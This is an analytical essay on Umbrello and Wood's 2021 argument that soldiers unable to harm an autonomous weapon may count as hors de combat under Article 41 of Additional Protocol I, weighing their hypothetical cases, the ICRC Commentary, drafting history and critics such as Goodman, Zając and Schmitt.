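# Steven Umbrello and Nathan Wood on autonomous weapons and hors de combat status

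## What the law protects and what the 2021 paper set out to show

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, French for "out of combat". In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (2021), Umbrello and Wood argue that as autonomous weapons grow more capable, more of the soldiers who face them will come under this protection, because a soldier who cannot harm the other side is already hors de combat.

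Steven Umbrello and Nathan Gabriel Wood are both philosophers. In 2021 Umbrello was at the University of Turin and Wood was at Ghent University. Umbrello writes mainly on the ethics and design of new technologies. Wood writes on the ethics of war, and published "The Problem with Killer Robots" in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2020. Their joint paper, published in the journal *Information* in May 2021, makes a legal argument based on the wording of Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states.

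### Article 41, part by part

In war, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers without having to show that the particular person they target was about to shoot. Article 41 is an exception to that permission. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) explains that an enemy who poses a military threat has no protection against attack but gains it once defenseless. The ICRC traces this principle to an article common to all four Geneva Conventions, which requires humane treatment for people taken out of the fight by sickness, wounds, detention "or any other cause".

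Article 41 has no such catch-all. The text printed in the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* gives three grounds, any one of which is enough. A healthy, armed soldier who has not surrendered can therefore qualify as hors de combat only under the first ground, by being "in the power of an adverse Party".

Prisoners are a clear example of this. The Case Matrix Network, an online service that collects authorities on how to prove war crimes, cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against Milomir Stakić, which held that people detained in the Omarska, Keraterm and Trnopolje camps were automatically hors de combat because they were detained. It also cites a Second World War case in which American troops had closely surrounded a German unit that was hiding from them with a wounded American officer as its prisoner. A captain ordered a lieutenant to have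 the prisoner killed, and a grenadier did so. The danger to the unit did not make the prisoner a lawful target again. Lawyers dispute whether the first ground also covers people whom nobody has yet captured, and much of Umbrello and Wood's argument depends on the answer.

The second ground is surrender, which the person must express clearly. Much of the guidance on what this means comes from the ICRC's 1987 *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, by Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues, which aims to explain the Protocols from their text and drafting history. It is influential but not binding. According to the passages that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, surrender on land needs no strict formalities. A soldier can lay down arms and raise both hands, or stop firing, wave a white flag and come out of shelter. An aircrew signals surrender by waggling the aircraft's wings, and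 a ship's crew does so by ceasing fire and lowering the flag. DCAF, a Geneva center that works on the governance of armed and security forces, notes that both Additional Protocols oblige states to spare a person who has surrendered. The ICRC lists a matching rule (Rule 47) in its study of customary law.

The third ground covers people whom wounds or sickness have left unconscious or otherwise incapacitated, "and therefore" unable to defend themselves. According to the Commentary, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, the duty to hold fire arises from this inability to defend oneself rather than from the wound itself. An attacker may still shoot a soldier who is preparing to fire, however badly wounded he is. But the text requires the inability to have a bodily cause, so the third ground does not cover a soldier who is defenseless only because his rifle is useless against armor.

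Article 41 protects a person on any of these three grounds only if they abstain from any hostile act and do not try to escape. The treaty does not define a hostile act, but a standard legal commentary by Bothe, Partsch and Solf takes it to mean conduct that shows the person is still taking part in the battle or directly supporting it. A person can therefore lose protection in a moment by reaching for a weapon.

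Hors de combat status can also begin and end as circumstances change. Article 42 forbids attacks on anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress. Once on the ground in enemy territory, the airman must get a chance to surrender, unless he is plainly engaging in a hostile act. The Commentary describes such an airman as temporarily hors de combat, as if he had lost consciousness. Airborne troops get no such protection, apparently because they are on their way into the fight, although a paratrooper in mid-air may be nearly as helpless as the pilot. The article is relevant to Umbrello and Wood's thesis because it shows that the law already allows for a status that depends on the situation, but does not treat helplessness at a given moment as enough.

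The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war, but soldiers who lay down their arms do not gain that status until they come into the enemy's power, which may be minutes or hours later. The legal scholar Michael Cottier, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, describes the ban on attacking people hors de combat as filling this gap. Umbrello and Wood likewise see Article 41 as meant to protect people who have left combat but have not yet been taken into custody. They also treat being out of combat as what all three grounds have in common. The ban has no end point, so it continues to protect prisoners after capture and overlaps with the Third Convention.

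Umbrello and Wood do not discuss the last paragraph of Article 41. It requires a force that takes prisoners under unusual conditions of combat and cannot evacuate them to release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. The obvious example is a small patrol far behind enemy lines. An armed drone seems to be another, since it cannot escort prisoners to the rear, if a drone can have people in its power at all.

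### Attacks made in ignorance

The first paragraph of Article 41 protects a person whom the attacker recognizes as hors de combat, and also one who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. Umbrello and Wood write that the second condition makes this protection more objective than some others in the law of war, since it holds even when the adversary fails to notice that the person is hors de combat.

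The words "in the circumstances" limit the protection that Article 41 gives. Suppose a patrol enters a trench after a bombardment and one of its members shoots a man who is lying face down, unarmed and unconscious. If anyone paying attention could have seen the man's condition, the shot breaches Article 41, even if the shooter never considered it. The gunners would not have breached the article if the same man had been lying behind a wall during the bombardment and no one could have known he was there. The article forbids making a protected person "the object of attack", so harming one is not always a breach. A wounded soldier still lying on the battlefield may die from fire that the enemy aimed at others, and Umbrello and Wood accept that this does not violate the rule.

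The treaty sets stricter conditions for war crimes. Article 85 lists the "grave breaches" of the Protocol, which count as war crimes. One is attacking a person "in the knowledge that he is hors de combat", if the attacker acts wilfully and causes death or serious injury. Negligence is therefore enough to breach Article 41, but not to make the attacker a war criminal under Article 85. Umbrello and Wood explain this in an appendix, adding that any targeting of a person the attacker knows to be hors de combat is a grave breach. This is a slight overstatement, because a shot that misses does not cause death or serious injury.

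Even when a breach is not a crime, a state that violates the Protocol must pay compensation under Article 91 "if the case demands", and it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Courts have also been unwilling to excuse an attacker's ignorance when the attacker caused it. At the postwar trial of the German naval commander Helmuth von Ruchteschell, which the Case Matrix Network cites as an authority, the judge advocate told the court that it could convict even if no signal of surrender had reached the German ship, as long as the accused had deliberately or recklessly made signaling impossible.

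The International Criminal Court has a corresponding crime. The Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(vi) Person hors de combat* lists its elements, which require the attacker to have been aware of the facts that gave the victim that status, but not of the legal label. If Umbrello and Wood are right about the law, a tank commander already knows every fact that would make the infantry ahead hors de combat when he can see that they have nothing that could hurt his tanks and nobody else within reach to hurt. Believing that the law allowed him to fire might not help him. In practice, a conviction on that basis seems very unlikely, because this reading of Article 41 is contested and the court's statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favor of the accused. The statute also describes a victim who has surrendered. Umbrello and Wood's reading can still be a good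 reason to write different orders.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapons system (AWS). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) use a working definition of an AWS as a weapon that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets without human intervention. Umbrello and Wood mean much the same by "full autonomy", the ability to select and engage a target with no human input at the time.

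A machine can meet this definition without being sophisticated or new. The definition covers the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself, faster than a crew could react. It also covers loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. A future ground vehicle that hunts infantry would qualify too. Umbrello and Wood's own examples are a lightly armored drone, a heavily armored assault platform, a sentry turret and an imaginary self-directing version of the Reaper, an American drone that human crews fly remotely.

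Article 41 protects persons, so it matters more for some of these weapons than for others. A gun that shoots only at missiles does not target persons, and a munition that homes in on radars raises the question only for the crew. The argument applies fully to weapons that select human targets, and most of all to those so well armored, or flying so high, that the people they target cannot harm them.

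Boulanin and colleagues describe two features that most AWS share. The weapon matches what its sensors detect against target profiles programmed in advance. And because the surroundings help to trigger the use of force, a person may decide to attack well ahead of time, based on assumptions about later conditions. The people who configure and launch the weapon may therefore not know whom it will strike, or where and when.

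The knowledge requirement for the war crime is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A rifleman who shoots a wounded man usually sees him first, but an officer who launched a loitering weapon an hour ago may know nothing about the person it has found, and the weapon itself cannot be prosecuted. Attacks that breach Article 41 without anyone committing a war crime may well become more common as weapons gain autonomy. Umbrello and Wood do not discuss this, but it makes the "should be recognized" standard more important for autonomous weapons than the criminal rule is.

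### The scope of the argument

Umbrello and Wood say they are mainly concerned with the first and third grounds of Article 41, being in the enemy's power and being incapacitated. Surrender comes up mostly in passing. This restriction is sensible, since a soldier who has clearly surrendered is hors de combat whatever weapon he faces, and they are interested in people whose status might change with the weapon. They read the article alongside the 1987 Commentary, then try that reading on invented cases, most of them about tanks or drones meeting infantry. From these cases they draw what might be called the powerlessness test, under which a fighter is hors de combat if he can harm no one on the other side and cannot contribute to the fighting.

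Umbrello and Wood also set aside the debate over banning autonomous weapons. They mention the main objections, which concern human dignity, command over systems that run on opaque machine learning, and sensors too crude to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, but they do not try to answer them. They think it feasible that autonomous weapons could fight more ethically than people do, but both supporters and opponents of a ban could accept all of the paper's claims about Article 41.

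The third restriction is that Umbrello and Wood defend only the "much more modest claim" that the law requires an AWS to be able to tell who is hors de combat. They do not claim that any present or near-future machine can. When they wrote, they thought the necessary sophistication was possible in principle but not yet technically plausible. They conclude from this that commanders must keep the final say over the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when and against whom force may be used), rather than that nobody should field such weapons yet.

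The strength of Umbrello and Wood's claim about the law varies within the paper. In its abstract, they say that soldiers who face a far superior machine are "in the power" of it, and so it ought not to target them. Later, they allow that even the infantry in their main example need not count as hors de combat, and they insist only that nobody can settle the matter by looking at one side's condition alone. This weaker claim is much easier to defend. It would still be a problem for an engineer who hoped to program one fixed checklist into every weapon, but it does not by itself rule out targeting anyone.

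## Why an enemy who can do no harm may count as out of combat

Umbrello and Wood argue mostly through examples and never list their premises. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Article 41 protects people who are no longer part of the fighting, even if nobody has captured them yet.
2. The 1987 Commentary counts a "defenseless adversary" among these people, whether or not he has laid down his arms.
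3. Armies lawfully bomb and shell people who have no defense against it. The Commentary can therefore only be right if "defenseless" means "powerless", that is, unable to do the enemy any harm.
4. A soldier who is powerless in this sense, and who cannot contribute to the fighting in some other way, is no longer part of it.
5. Whether a soldier is powerless depends on both sides' weapons and armor, on who else is nearby, and on the terrain.
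6. So a healthy, armed soldier who has not surrendered may be hors de combat when he meets one enemy and a lawful target when he meets another.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the powerlessness test. Umbrello and Wood also argue more briefly from the phrase "in the power of an adverse Party". They write that a man with the means to defend himself and thwart capture is in nobody's power. That seems right, but they need the converse, that a man without such means is in his enemy's power, which does not follow. A platoon under fire from guns twenty kilometers away has no defense against them, yet the gunners cannot search its soldiers, arrest them or give them orders.

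### Tanks and riflemen

In the first case, Tanker, a Coalition tank brigade encounters an Iraqi infantry platoon in the desert during the First Gulf War, far from any friendly troops or civilians. The crews can see through their sights that the Iraqis have only small arms, and they see no radio for calling for help or reporting the tanks' position. The crews could drive on, disarm the Iraqis, take them prisoner, or kill them at no risk to themselves. The Iraqis are healthy and have not offered to surrender. But their weapons cannot harm the tanks, and Umbrello and Wood conclude that the platoon is out of combat from the tankers' point of view.

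Armies try to attack people who cannot hit back, which is much of the reason they call in aircraft or artillery. If being defenseless were enough for protection, many ordinary strikes would be unlawful, and nobody thinks they are. Umbrello and Wood accept this objection, but they would reword the Commentary rather than ignore it, replacing "defenseless" with "powerless". A soldier is defenseless if he cannot protect himself against a particular attacker, but he is powerless only if he also cannot hurt anyone else on the attacker's side. Infantry can rarely do anything about the aircraft attacking them, but if the aircraft is supporting ground troops, the infantry can still kill those troops.

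Tanker with Trooper isolates this difference. The desert, the tanks and the Iraqis are the same, but the tanks are now escorting Coalition foot soldiers who are about as well armed as the Iraqis. The Iraqis are, if anything, more badly outmatched than before, but they can now kill somebody, so they are in combat and the tanks may fire on them.

The second case shows that being defenseless is not enough for protection, but not that being powerless is. Someone who thinks both platoons are lawful targets can agree with everything Umbrello and Wood say about the foot soldiers. The claim that powerlessness is enough rests on the reader's reaction to Tanker, so it is a large concession that even these Iraqis need not "necessarily" be protected. The other cases that might support the claim, a stranded train and a company of fighters under a drone, have difficulties of their own.

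Umbrello and Wood also see "a potential case" that killing powerless men violates the principle of military necessity, whatever the men's status, because it uses up ammunition and gains almost nothing. This argument also depends on the platoon staying harmless, since killing men who could ambush a fuel truck the next morning would gain something.

### Two trains

The new wording still allows close air support, but it does not obviously allow a strike deep behind the lines, where the people under attack can hurt nobody at the time. Umbrello and Wood raise this objection themselves with the example of a train carrying tanks and their crews to the front. The train is still far from the front and will not unload for some time. The crews are not fighting and may have no defense against an air attack, but it is legal to attack the train.

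Umbrello and Wood say there is "no direct response which can be given" to this. They point out instead that the law on hors de combat status is not fully coherent. It protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks, although neither can fight at that moment. So it would not be surprising if the law also treated the train and the Iraqi platoon differently.

The comparison with sleeping soldiers helps Umbrello and Wood less than they suppose. There is a fairly good reason to treat a sleeping soldier differently, since a shout will wake him but will do little to rouse a soldier with a serious head wound. According to the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), an armed force can give any of its members a combat role at any time, so the enemy may attack them while they sleep or queue for food. The manual cites a card issued to the 101st Airborne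 Division in Iraq in 2003, which instructs soldiers to shoot an unarmed enemy soldier who sees an American and only stares. The Lieber Institute's *Hors De Combat* quotes a different passage of the manual, under which wounded soldiers are protected only if they are "wholly disabled from fighting".

The philosopher Maciek Zając, who commented on a draft of the 2021 paper, gives a fuller explanation. His *Spare Not a Naked Soldier* (2022) replies to Daniel Restrepo, who defends "naked soldiers", men whom the enemy catches bathing or resting, unaware that they are in danger. Restrepo accepts that killing them is legal, but argues in *Excuses, justifications, and the just war tradition* that it can only be excused, not morally justified. Zając answers that nobody can fight a war without sleeping and washing, just as nobody can drive across town without stopping at red lights. He calls the sleeper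 "a reliably recurrent threat", and the same might be said of the crews on the train.

Zając also argues that a rule protecting soldiers from attack whenever they are half an hour away from being dangerous would protect units marching to the front, most reserves, and units that had briefly run out of ammunition. It would apply even more strongly to staff officers planning an offensive months ahead. He calls this doctrine "War Presentism" and regards it as absurd. Umbrello and Wood distance themselves from Restrepo, whose conclusion they find stricter than theirs and liable "to prove too much". The moving train case suggests that their own test has the same problem.

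Recurrence cannot be the whole explanation, because the law protects a man knocked unconscious by a shell even though he may be back with his unit within days. Zając points out another difference. No committed soldier would choose to be captured, gravely wounded or shipwrecked, but any soldier would be glad of a bath during which he could not lawfully be attacked. Powerless soldiers fall in between. Nobody wants to meet a tank with only a rifle, but a commander who knew that the rule protected powerless soldiers might deliberately send riflemen past the enemy's tanks to a place where their rifles would be useful.

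In the next case the same train is stuck behind a deep river because every strong bridge across it has been destroyed as part of the war effort. The tanks work but cannot reach the fighting. Umbrello and Wood conclude that they are out of combat "because the bridges are out", which has nothing to do with the condition of the tanks or the men. In an appendix, they add that the attacker needs a degree of certainty that the bridges will stay down. They also add that a state fighting to disarm its enemy might still destroy the tanks, but arguably only if it could spare the crews, since it could otherwise deal with the tanks after the war.

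The problem of time is less serious in this case, because these soldiers cannot arrive at all. But it is still hard to believe that anyone could be certain of that. Army engineers could build a bridge, or the crews could cross by boat and fight without their tanks. Zając also points out that a force can be useful "through its mere presence", because the other side has to plan around it. Here, the other side would have to keep watching the river. Few people still serving in an army are really unable to contribute to the fighting.

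### The company in the hills

The last two cases involve an autonomous weapon. In High-Value Target, a commander and his legal advisers judge a strike on an insurgent leader lawful, and the commander sends a fully autonomous Reaper drone to kill him. On the way, the drone passes over a company of heavily armed enemy fighters, isolated in the hills. Their weapons are useless against a Reaper, so Umbrello and Wood consider them to be in the same position as the Iraqis in Tanker. In High-Value Target with SEALs, the commander instead sends a team of Navy SEALs (American special forces) in ground vehicles, with the drone supporting them from above. The team runs into the same company. Because the company can kill the SEALs, the drone may attack it.

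| Case | Armed? | Defenseless? | Able to harm anyone? | Status in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker | Yes, rifles | Yes | No | Hors de combat, though "not necessarily" |
| Tanker with Trooper | Yes, rifles | Yes | Yes, the foot soldiers | Lawful target |
| Moving train | Yes, tanks | Perhaps | Not yet | Lawful target |
| Stranded train | Yes, tanks | Perhaps | Not while the bridges are down | Hors de combat |
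| High-Value Target | Yes, heavily | Yes | Nobody within reach | "Arguably" hors de combat |
| High-Value Target with SEALs | Yes, heavily | Yes, against the drone | Yes, the SEALs | "Arguably" a lawful target |

The insurgent leader complicates the drone case. He can do no more to a Reaper than the company can, yet killing him is assumed to be lawful. Presumably he is in combat because he sends people to attack others. But the company can also attack others, though not while the drone is overhead. In their appendix, Umbrello and Wood similarly say that insurgents targeted by drones may be in combat, or "at least close enough to combat" to be lawful targets, if they are in a position to harm friendly forces or third parties. Fighters can usually walk out of the hills, so by that standard the company also seems to be a lawful target, unless it is as thoroughly cut off as the train behind the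 river.

### What the stronger side may still do

The protection only requires the tankers in Tanker not to make the Iraqis the object of attack. They have no duty to take prisoners, or to provide the food and care that prisoners are owed. They may drive on, or they may order the Iraqis to throw down their rifles so that the tanks can crush the rifles. Umbrello and Wood write that the Iraqis then "must act the prisoner or the enemy", so they become lawful targets again if they disobey.

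This arrangement answers part of the worry about time. If the tankers fear that the platoon will ambush someone tomorrow, they can take away its rifles today, and fire if it refuses. The arrangement works much less well for a Reaper, which has no way to collect rifles. The company may not know that the drone is there, so it has no chance to comply. The test is therefore easier to accept for a tank than for the aircraft that Umbrello and Wood use as their main example of an autonomous weapon.

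The conditions in Article 41 also fit powerless soldiers rather badly. The Iraqis are supposed to be out of combat because their fire cannot hurt the tanks, but firing would presumably be a hostile act, so they would lose their protection by firing even though they were still powerless. The ban on trying to escape makes sense for prisoners but is even harder to apply to infantry that nobody has captured. They will very often run from tanks, and if running counts as an attempt to escape, those who run lose their protection too.

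### How sure the tankers must be

The journal published its peer reviews alongside the paper. One of the three anonymous reviewers, who had more than twenty years of military experience, doubted that machines could win "hearts and minds" and wanted a section on method. Another praised the paper's "surprisingly counterintuitive conclusion" and asked for no changes. The remaining reviewer made the most serious criticism, calling the cases "highly idealized". This reviewer argued that coalition officers could not be sure the Iraqis had only small arms and would sensibly assume that there might be something heavier nearby, and asked how a drone could be sure that a company of fighters was no danger to it.

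Umbrello and Wood replied that the argument applies only where the stronger side is relatively certain. If the tankers are in doubt, they may use force. The published paper states this condition and adds that the tankers have no evidence of hidden communications equipment. The earlier version includes neither point. The reply is fair, but it means the test protects fewer people, since doubt is so common in war. Wood has since moved further toward the reviewer's view, writing in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that no enemy is truly defenseless unless detained or incapacitated.

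Umbrello and Wood also replied that an army can sometimes know before fighting starts that the enemy cannot counter a particular weapon. Their example is the 1993 United Nations operation in Somalia. They say General William Garrison asked for M1 Abrams tanks, and the published paper adds an AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that fires on targets below. Neither arrived. If they had, the Somali militias would almost certainly have been unable to harm either. The paper limits the claim to fighting in the countryside, because in populated areas the militias could still have harmed civilians.

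Some of these details are wrong. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, it was Major General Thomas Montgomery who asked for four M1 tanks, along with armored infantry vehicles and artillery, on September 14, 1993. Defense Secretary Les Aspin did not approve the tanks. AC-130s had already carried out strikes in Somalia that June, and left in late August. The Los Angeles Times' *Armor Discounted as Factor in Somalia Raid* (1994) also names Montgomery as the officer who requested the armor. It reports that Garrison told the Senate that tanks would not have significantly reduced American casualties in the October 3 raid, in which 18 Rangers died.

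The mistake about the general does not affect the argument, but the reason for the request does. Montgomery wanted heavy forces to protect supply convoys and installations in and around Mogadishu after a series of mines, mortar attacks and ambushes. The tanks would have worked alongside trucks and soldiers, and the militias could certainly have killed the soldiers, as in Tanker with Trooper. Armor in general was not safe in the city either. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, perhaps a thousand Somalis attacked an American and Pakistani force on September 9, and the force had to abandon a Pakistani tank. Somalia is therefore a poor example of an enemy who could harm nobody, though it is decent evidence that an army can know its tanks are far better than anything the enemy has.

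### Powerless for how long, and against whom?

Suppose that the SEALs set out an hour after the drone, along a road that passes below the company. The company cannot hurt anybody when the drone flies over, but it can hurt the SEALs an hour later. If the drone has to wait until then to fire, it may lose its best chance to protect the team. But if the harm the company could do in an hour justifies firing at once, it is hard to see why the harm it could do tomorrow would not.

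Umbrello and Wood never say how long an enemy must be unable to do harm. They ask about people who cannot defend themselves during an engagement "even though they might be threatening later", and most of their verdicts seem to assume that only the engagement matters. This gives the results they want for the platoon and the company, but it also protects the crews on the moving train. If the period is the rest of the war, the train is a lawful target, as it should be, but so are the Iraqis in Tanker and the company in the hills, who may well meet someone they can harm before the war is over. A period in between, say a day, would protect a train two days from the front but not one half a day away, and nothing in Article 41 suggests such a figure. Umbrello and Wood might do better to drop the question of time and say that the crews on the train are on their way into the fight, as airborne troops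 are when they jump. That would still not settle the case of the sleeping soldier, who is not on his way into a fight.

Whom the enemy must be unable to harm matters just as much. If only the attacker counted, close air support would often be unlawful, so Umbrello and Wood include the attacker's comrades. They also include third parties when discussing drone strikes, and later civilians in a contested city. Each addition makes the test more sensible, but fewer people then count as out of combat. A tank brigade cannot go far without fuel trucks, whose drivers are not behind armor. Unless the tankers disarm the platoon before they leave, even the Iraqis in Tanker may be able to harm those drivers when the trucks arrive.

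## Whether the law supports this reading

Article 41 does not mention powerless soldiers. It protects them only if they are "in the power of an adverse Party". Umbrello and Wood argue that they are, relying mainly on one sentence of the 1987 Commentary.

### One paragraph of the Commentary

The sentence comes from paragraph 1612, where Jean de Preux, who wrote this part of the Commentary, was explaining a small difference in wording. The Third Geneva Convention protects soldiers who have "fallen into the power" of the enemy, whereas Article 41 protects anyone who "is" in the enemy's power. De Preux thought the difference could matter because some people held that the Convention applied only from the moment of capture. He added that land forces may have such "overwhelmingly superior" firepower that they can force the enemy to stop fighting, and that some armies forbid surrender even when their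 soldiers have nothing left to fight with. He concluded that a defenseless adversary is hors de combat "whether or not he has laid ...".

Taken literally, this would outlaw much ordinary bombing and shelling, so Umbrello and Wood change "defenseless" to "powerless". They explain in an appendix why they did not dismiss the sentence as a mistake. Under its Statute, the International Court of Justice must use the teachings of leading scholars as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law, and they regard the ICRC as one of the most respected authorities on the subject. So if its Commentary seems to conflict with common opinion or state practice, they think it better to look for a plausible interpretation that removes the conflict.

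The Statute supports Umbrello and Wood less than this suggests. It allows a court to consult scholars as evidence of what the law is, but the court may still conclude that the scholars were wrong. Another charitable reading is that "defenseless" could describe a man who has fired his last round and is still holding the rifle, or one whom enemy soldiers have at gunpoint. That would explain why it does not matter whether he has laid down his arms, and it would not restrict the use of artillery. It would not protect a platoon with loaded rifles. Umbrello and Wood do not explain why their reading is better than this one.

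### The drafting of Article 41

Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, makes the best case for a wide reading in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). Umbrello and Wood cite his article for a point about military necessity but do not use his history of Article 41, which would have helped them more.

Goodman shows that the wording of the treaties became broader over time. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the prisoner-of-war convention of 1929 referred to capture. The 1949 convention replaced this with "fallen into the power", and the 1977 Protocol uses "in the power". In 1970 the UN Secretary-General proposed a ban on killing a combatant who had obviously laid down his arms or obviously had no weapons left, even if he had not offered to surrender. The ICRC's draft of 1973 covered an enemy who, having laid down his arms, "no longer has any means of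 defence". The drafters had in mind, among others, troops who had been ordered not to surrender and had used up their means of fighting.

At the treaty conference, Uruguay and Venezuela wanted to delete the phrase, and Spain wanted to reword or drop it. Proposals to protect only the wounded, the sick and those who surrendered did not win enough support. The final text left out "means of defence" but made being in the enemy's power a separate ground of protection. Goodman concludes that this broader phrase can include the people the draft was meant to protect. The treatise by Bothe, Partsch and Solf supports him, stating that protection begins when a soldier can no longer resist "either because he has been overpowered or is weaponless".

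Ian Henderson, in a 2009 book on targeting, reached the opposite conclusion because the conference had rejected a Brazilian amendment containing almost the same phrase. Goodman replies that the phrase was already in the ICRC's draft, and that Brazil's real aim was to define surrender. This is a good answer to Henderson, but it does not show that the conference accepted the wide meaning. The American rapporteur, George Aldrich, reported that the definition had taken "considerable effort" and that nobody had expressed a reservation about the result. Negotiators often reach that kind of agreement by choosing words that each side can interpret in its own way. Goodman also notes that the Commentary matches the explanation the ICRC gave when it introduced the draft, but both came from de Preux.

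The larger difficulty for the powerlessness test is that nearly all of this history concerns people without usable weapons. De Preux told the conference that there had to be either surrender or an objective cause, "the destruction of means of combat". The Iraqi platoon in Tanker still has working rifles. Goodman makes it plausible that Article 41 protects a soldier who has run out of ammunition, even before anyone has captured him, which is roughly the first step of Umbrello and Wood's argument. But he does not show that it protects a soldier whose ammunition is useless only against a particular enemy. The remark about superior firepower comes closest to supporting that, but it applies only where the stronger side can make the enemy stop fighting.

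### Killing that serves no purpose

Goodman also makes an argument that does not depend on who is hors de combat. Article 35 of the Protocol forbids methods of warfare that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". He takes this to rule out killing an enemy when it is manifestly unnecessary, for instance when capture would work just as well and would not endanger the attackers. Two of his examples resemble the cases in the 2021 paper. In one, a fighter who has lost his last weapon crouches, surrounded by enemy rifles, and shouts that he will not surrender. In the other, a man with a handgun is hiding at the bottom of a well, without food or a rope, and soldiers under no time pressure drop grenades on him.

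Like the Iraqi platoon, the man in the well is armed but cannot harm anyone who stays back from the edge. However, he cannot leave, while the Iraqis can leave and fight someone else, so killing them is not clearly pointless.

Goodman traces his rule to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states agreed that disabling enemy soldiers is enough and that weapons should not make their death inevitable. In 1973 a group of experts, most of them from governments, met in Geneva and wrote that a combatant who can be taken prisoner should not be injured, and that one who can be stopped by injury should not be killed. Goodman shows that this statement came from the group's joint report, though critics had treated it as the private opinion of Jean Pictet, a former vice president of the ICRC. Goodman admits that the Protocol does not expressly codify the rule and that there is arguably too little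 state practice to make it customary law.

Many lawyers rejected the argument. On a law blog, Kevin Jon Heller disputed the use of Article 35, as he recounts in *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (Opinio Juris, 2013). Corn, Blank and colleagues, in *Capture Instead of Kill*, accused Goodman of confusing law with policy. Armies often prefer to capture people because prisoners can be questioned, but that preference does not oblige them to do so. Goodman restated his claim in *What the Critics of the "Lesser Evil" Rule (Still) Get Wrong*. The dispute went on for years, and Greenawalt defended a wartime duty to use less restrictive means than killing in *Targeted Capture* (2018).

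Even if Goodman is right, his rule would do little to protect the people in the 2021 paper. It applies when the attacker could capture the enemy instead. Tank crews might be able to take prisoners, but a Reaper cannot, so the rule would not stop it from attacking the company in the hills.

### Custom, manuals and "effective capture"

Customary law matters here because Article 41 does not bind everyone in these examples. The United States has signed the Protocol but never ratified it, although the Lieber Institute reports that a review by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff found Article 41 acceptable as a restatement of the law. The drone cases also involve insurgents, and the Protocol mainly covers wars between states. The customary rule applies both to wars between states and to wars against insurgents.

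*List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, by Henckaerts, gives the full text of that rule, which is Rule 47 in the ICRC's study. The rule protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone who is defenseless "because of unconsciousness, shipwreck, wounds or sickness". Being outgunned is not among the causes. If "in the power" already covered every defenseless enemy, there would be little reason to list the causes of defenselessness. The same is true of the third ground in Article 41. Changing "defenseless" to "powerless" does not help, because an unconscious man is powerless too. This is not conclusive, since Rule 47 also leaves "in the power" undefined and treaty drafters sometimes repeat a point to be safe, but it counts against Umbrello and Wood.

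Military manuals are less clear. Goodman quotes the US Navy's 1987 handbook, which prohibits attacking a combatant who is "no longer capable of resistance", and he lists similar provisions from more than a dozen other countries. A soldier who has lost all his weapons might fit this description, but a platoon that can still shoot is capable of resisting, even if hopelessly.

American military lawyers seem to read the protection narrowly even for the wounded. Major Adam Reitz, who teaches them, describes a classroom exercise in an article for the Lieber Institute in which a soldier shot in the thigh drops his weapon, starts to bandage himself and screams for a medic. Most of the students who speak up say he may still be attacked, usually because the gun is within reach. When Reitz makes the wounded man an American, most say he is hors de combat. Reitz partly blames the wording of the US manual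 and wants to replace it with the language of Article 41. But he too insists that the wound must be what makes the man unable to defend himself. Lawyers who hesitate to protect this man are unlikely to accept that an unwounded soldier with a rifle is protected.

Doing nothing does not amount to surrender either. In *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, Buchan proposes a three-part test. The person must clearly show by some act that he no longer intends to fight, the other side must reasonably be able to recognize this, and he must submit unconditionally. Buchan mentions an earlier study by Horace Robertson of Iraqi soldiers on oil platforms whom American helicopters attacked during the First Gulf War. Robertson asked whether the Iraqis had effectively expressed an intention to surrender, a question that would matter much less if being outmatched were enough to make a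 soldier hors de combat.

Some practice supports Goodman. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killing, Israel's Supreme Court held that the army may not attack a civilian taking part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means. This is a legal limit, not just a policy, but it concerns civilians who have joined the fighting and does not obviously extend to soldiers in a regular army.

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, offers a compromise in *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), his reply to Goodman. He denies that the law requires anyone to wound or capture an enemy instead of killing him, but he would extend hors de combat status to fighters who have been "effectively captured". He thinks this would often lead to the same result as Goodman's rule. It would presumably protect the man surrounded by riflemen, whatever he shouts. It also fits a passage elsewhere in the Commentary,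 reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, under which people fall into the enemy's power once the enemy "is able to impose its will upon them".

This seems the best reading of the first ground. It lets "in the power" cover some people who have not been formally captured, without making it unlawful to shell an enemy who cannot shell back. But it does not obviously protect the platoon in Tanker. The crews would have to climb out of their tanks to take the Iraqis into custody, and the Iraqis could then shoot them. Until the Iraqis put down their rifles, it is hard to say that anyone has effectively captured them. The drone has not captured the company in the hills either, and there is no enemy near the stranded train.

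### Sleeping and naked soldiers

Just after the paragraph on defenseless enemies, the Commentary extends the protection to an unarmed soldier who is on leave or "surprised in his sleep by the adversary", as the Case Matrix Network also records. This is a problem for Umbrello and Wood, whose answer to the objection about the moving train relied on the law not protecting sleeping soldiers. State practice supports them, but the Commentary, which they want to read charitably, seems to contradict them. If de Preux overstated the law's protection of sleeping soldiers, he may also have overstated its protection of defenseless ones.

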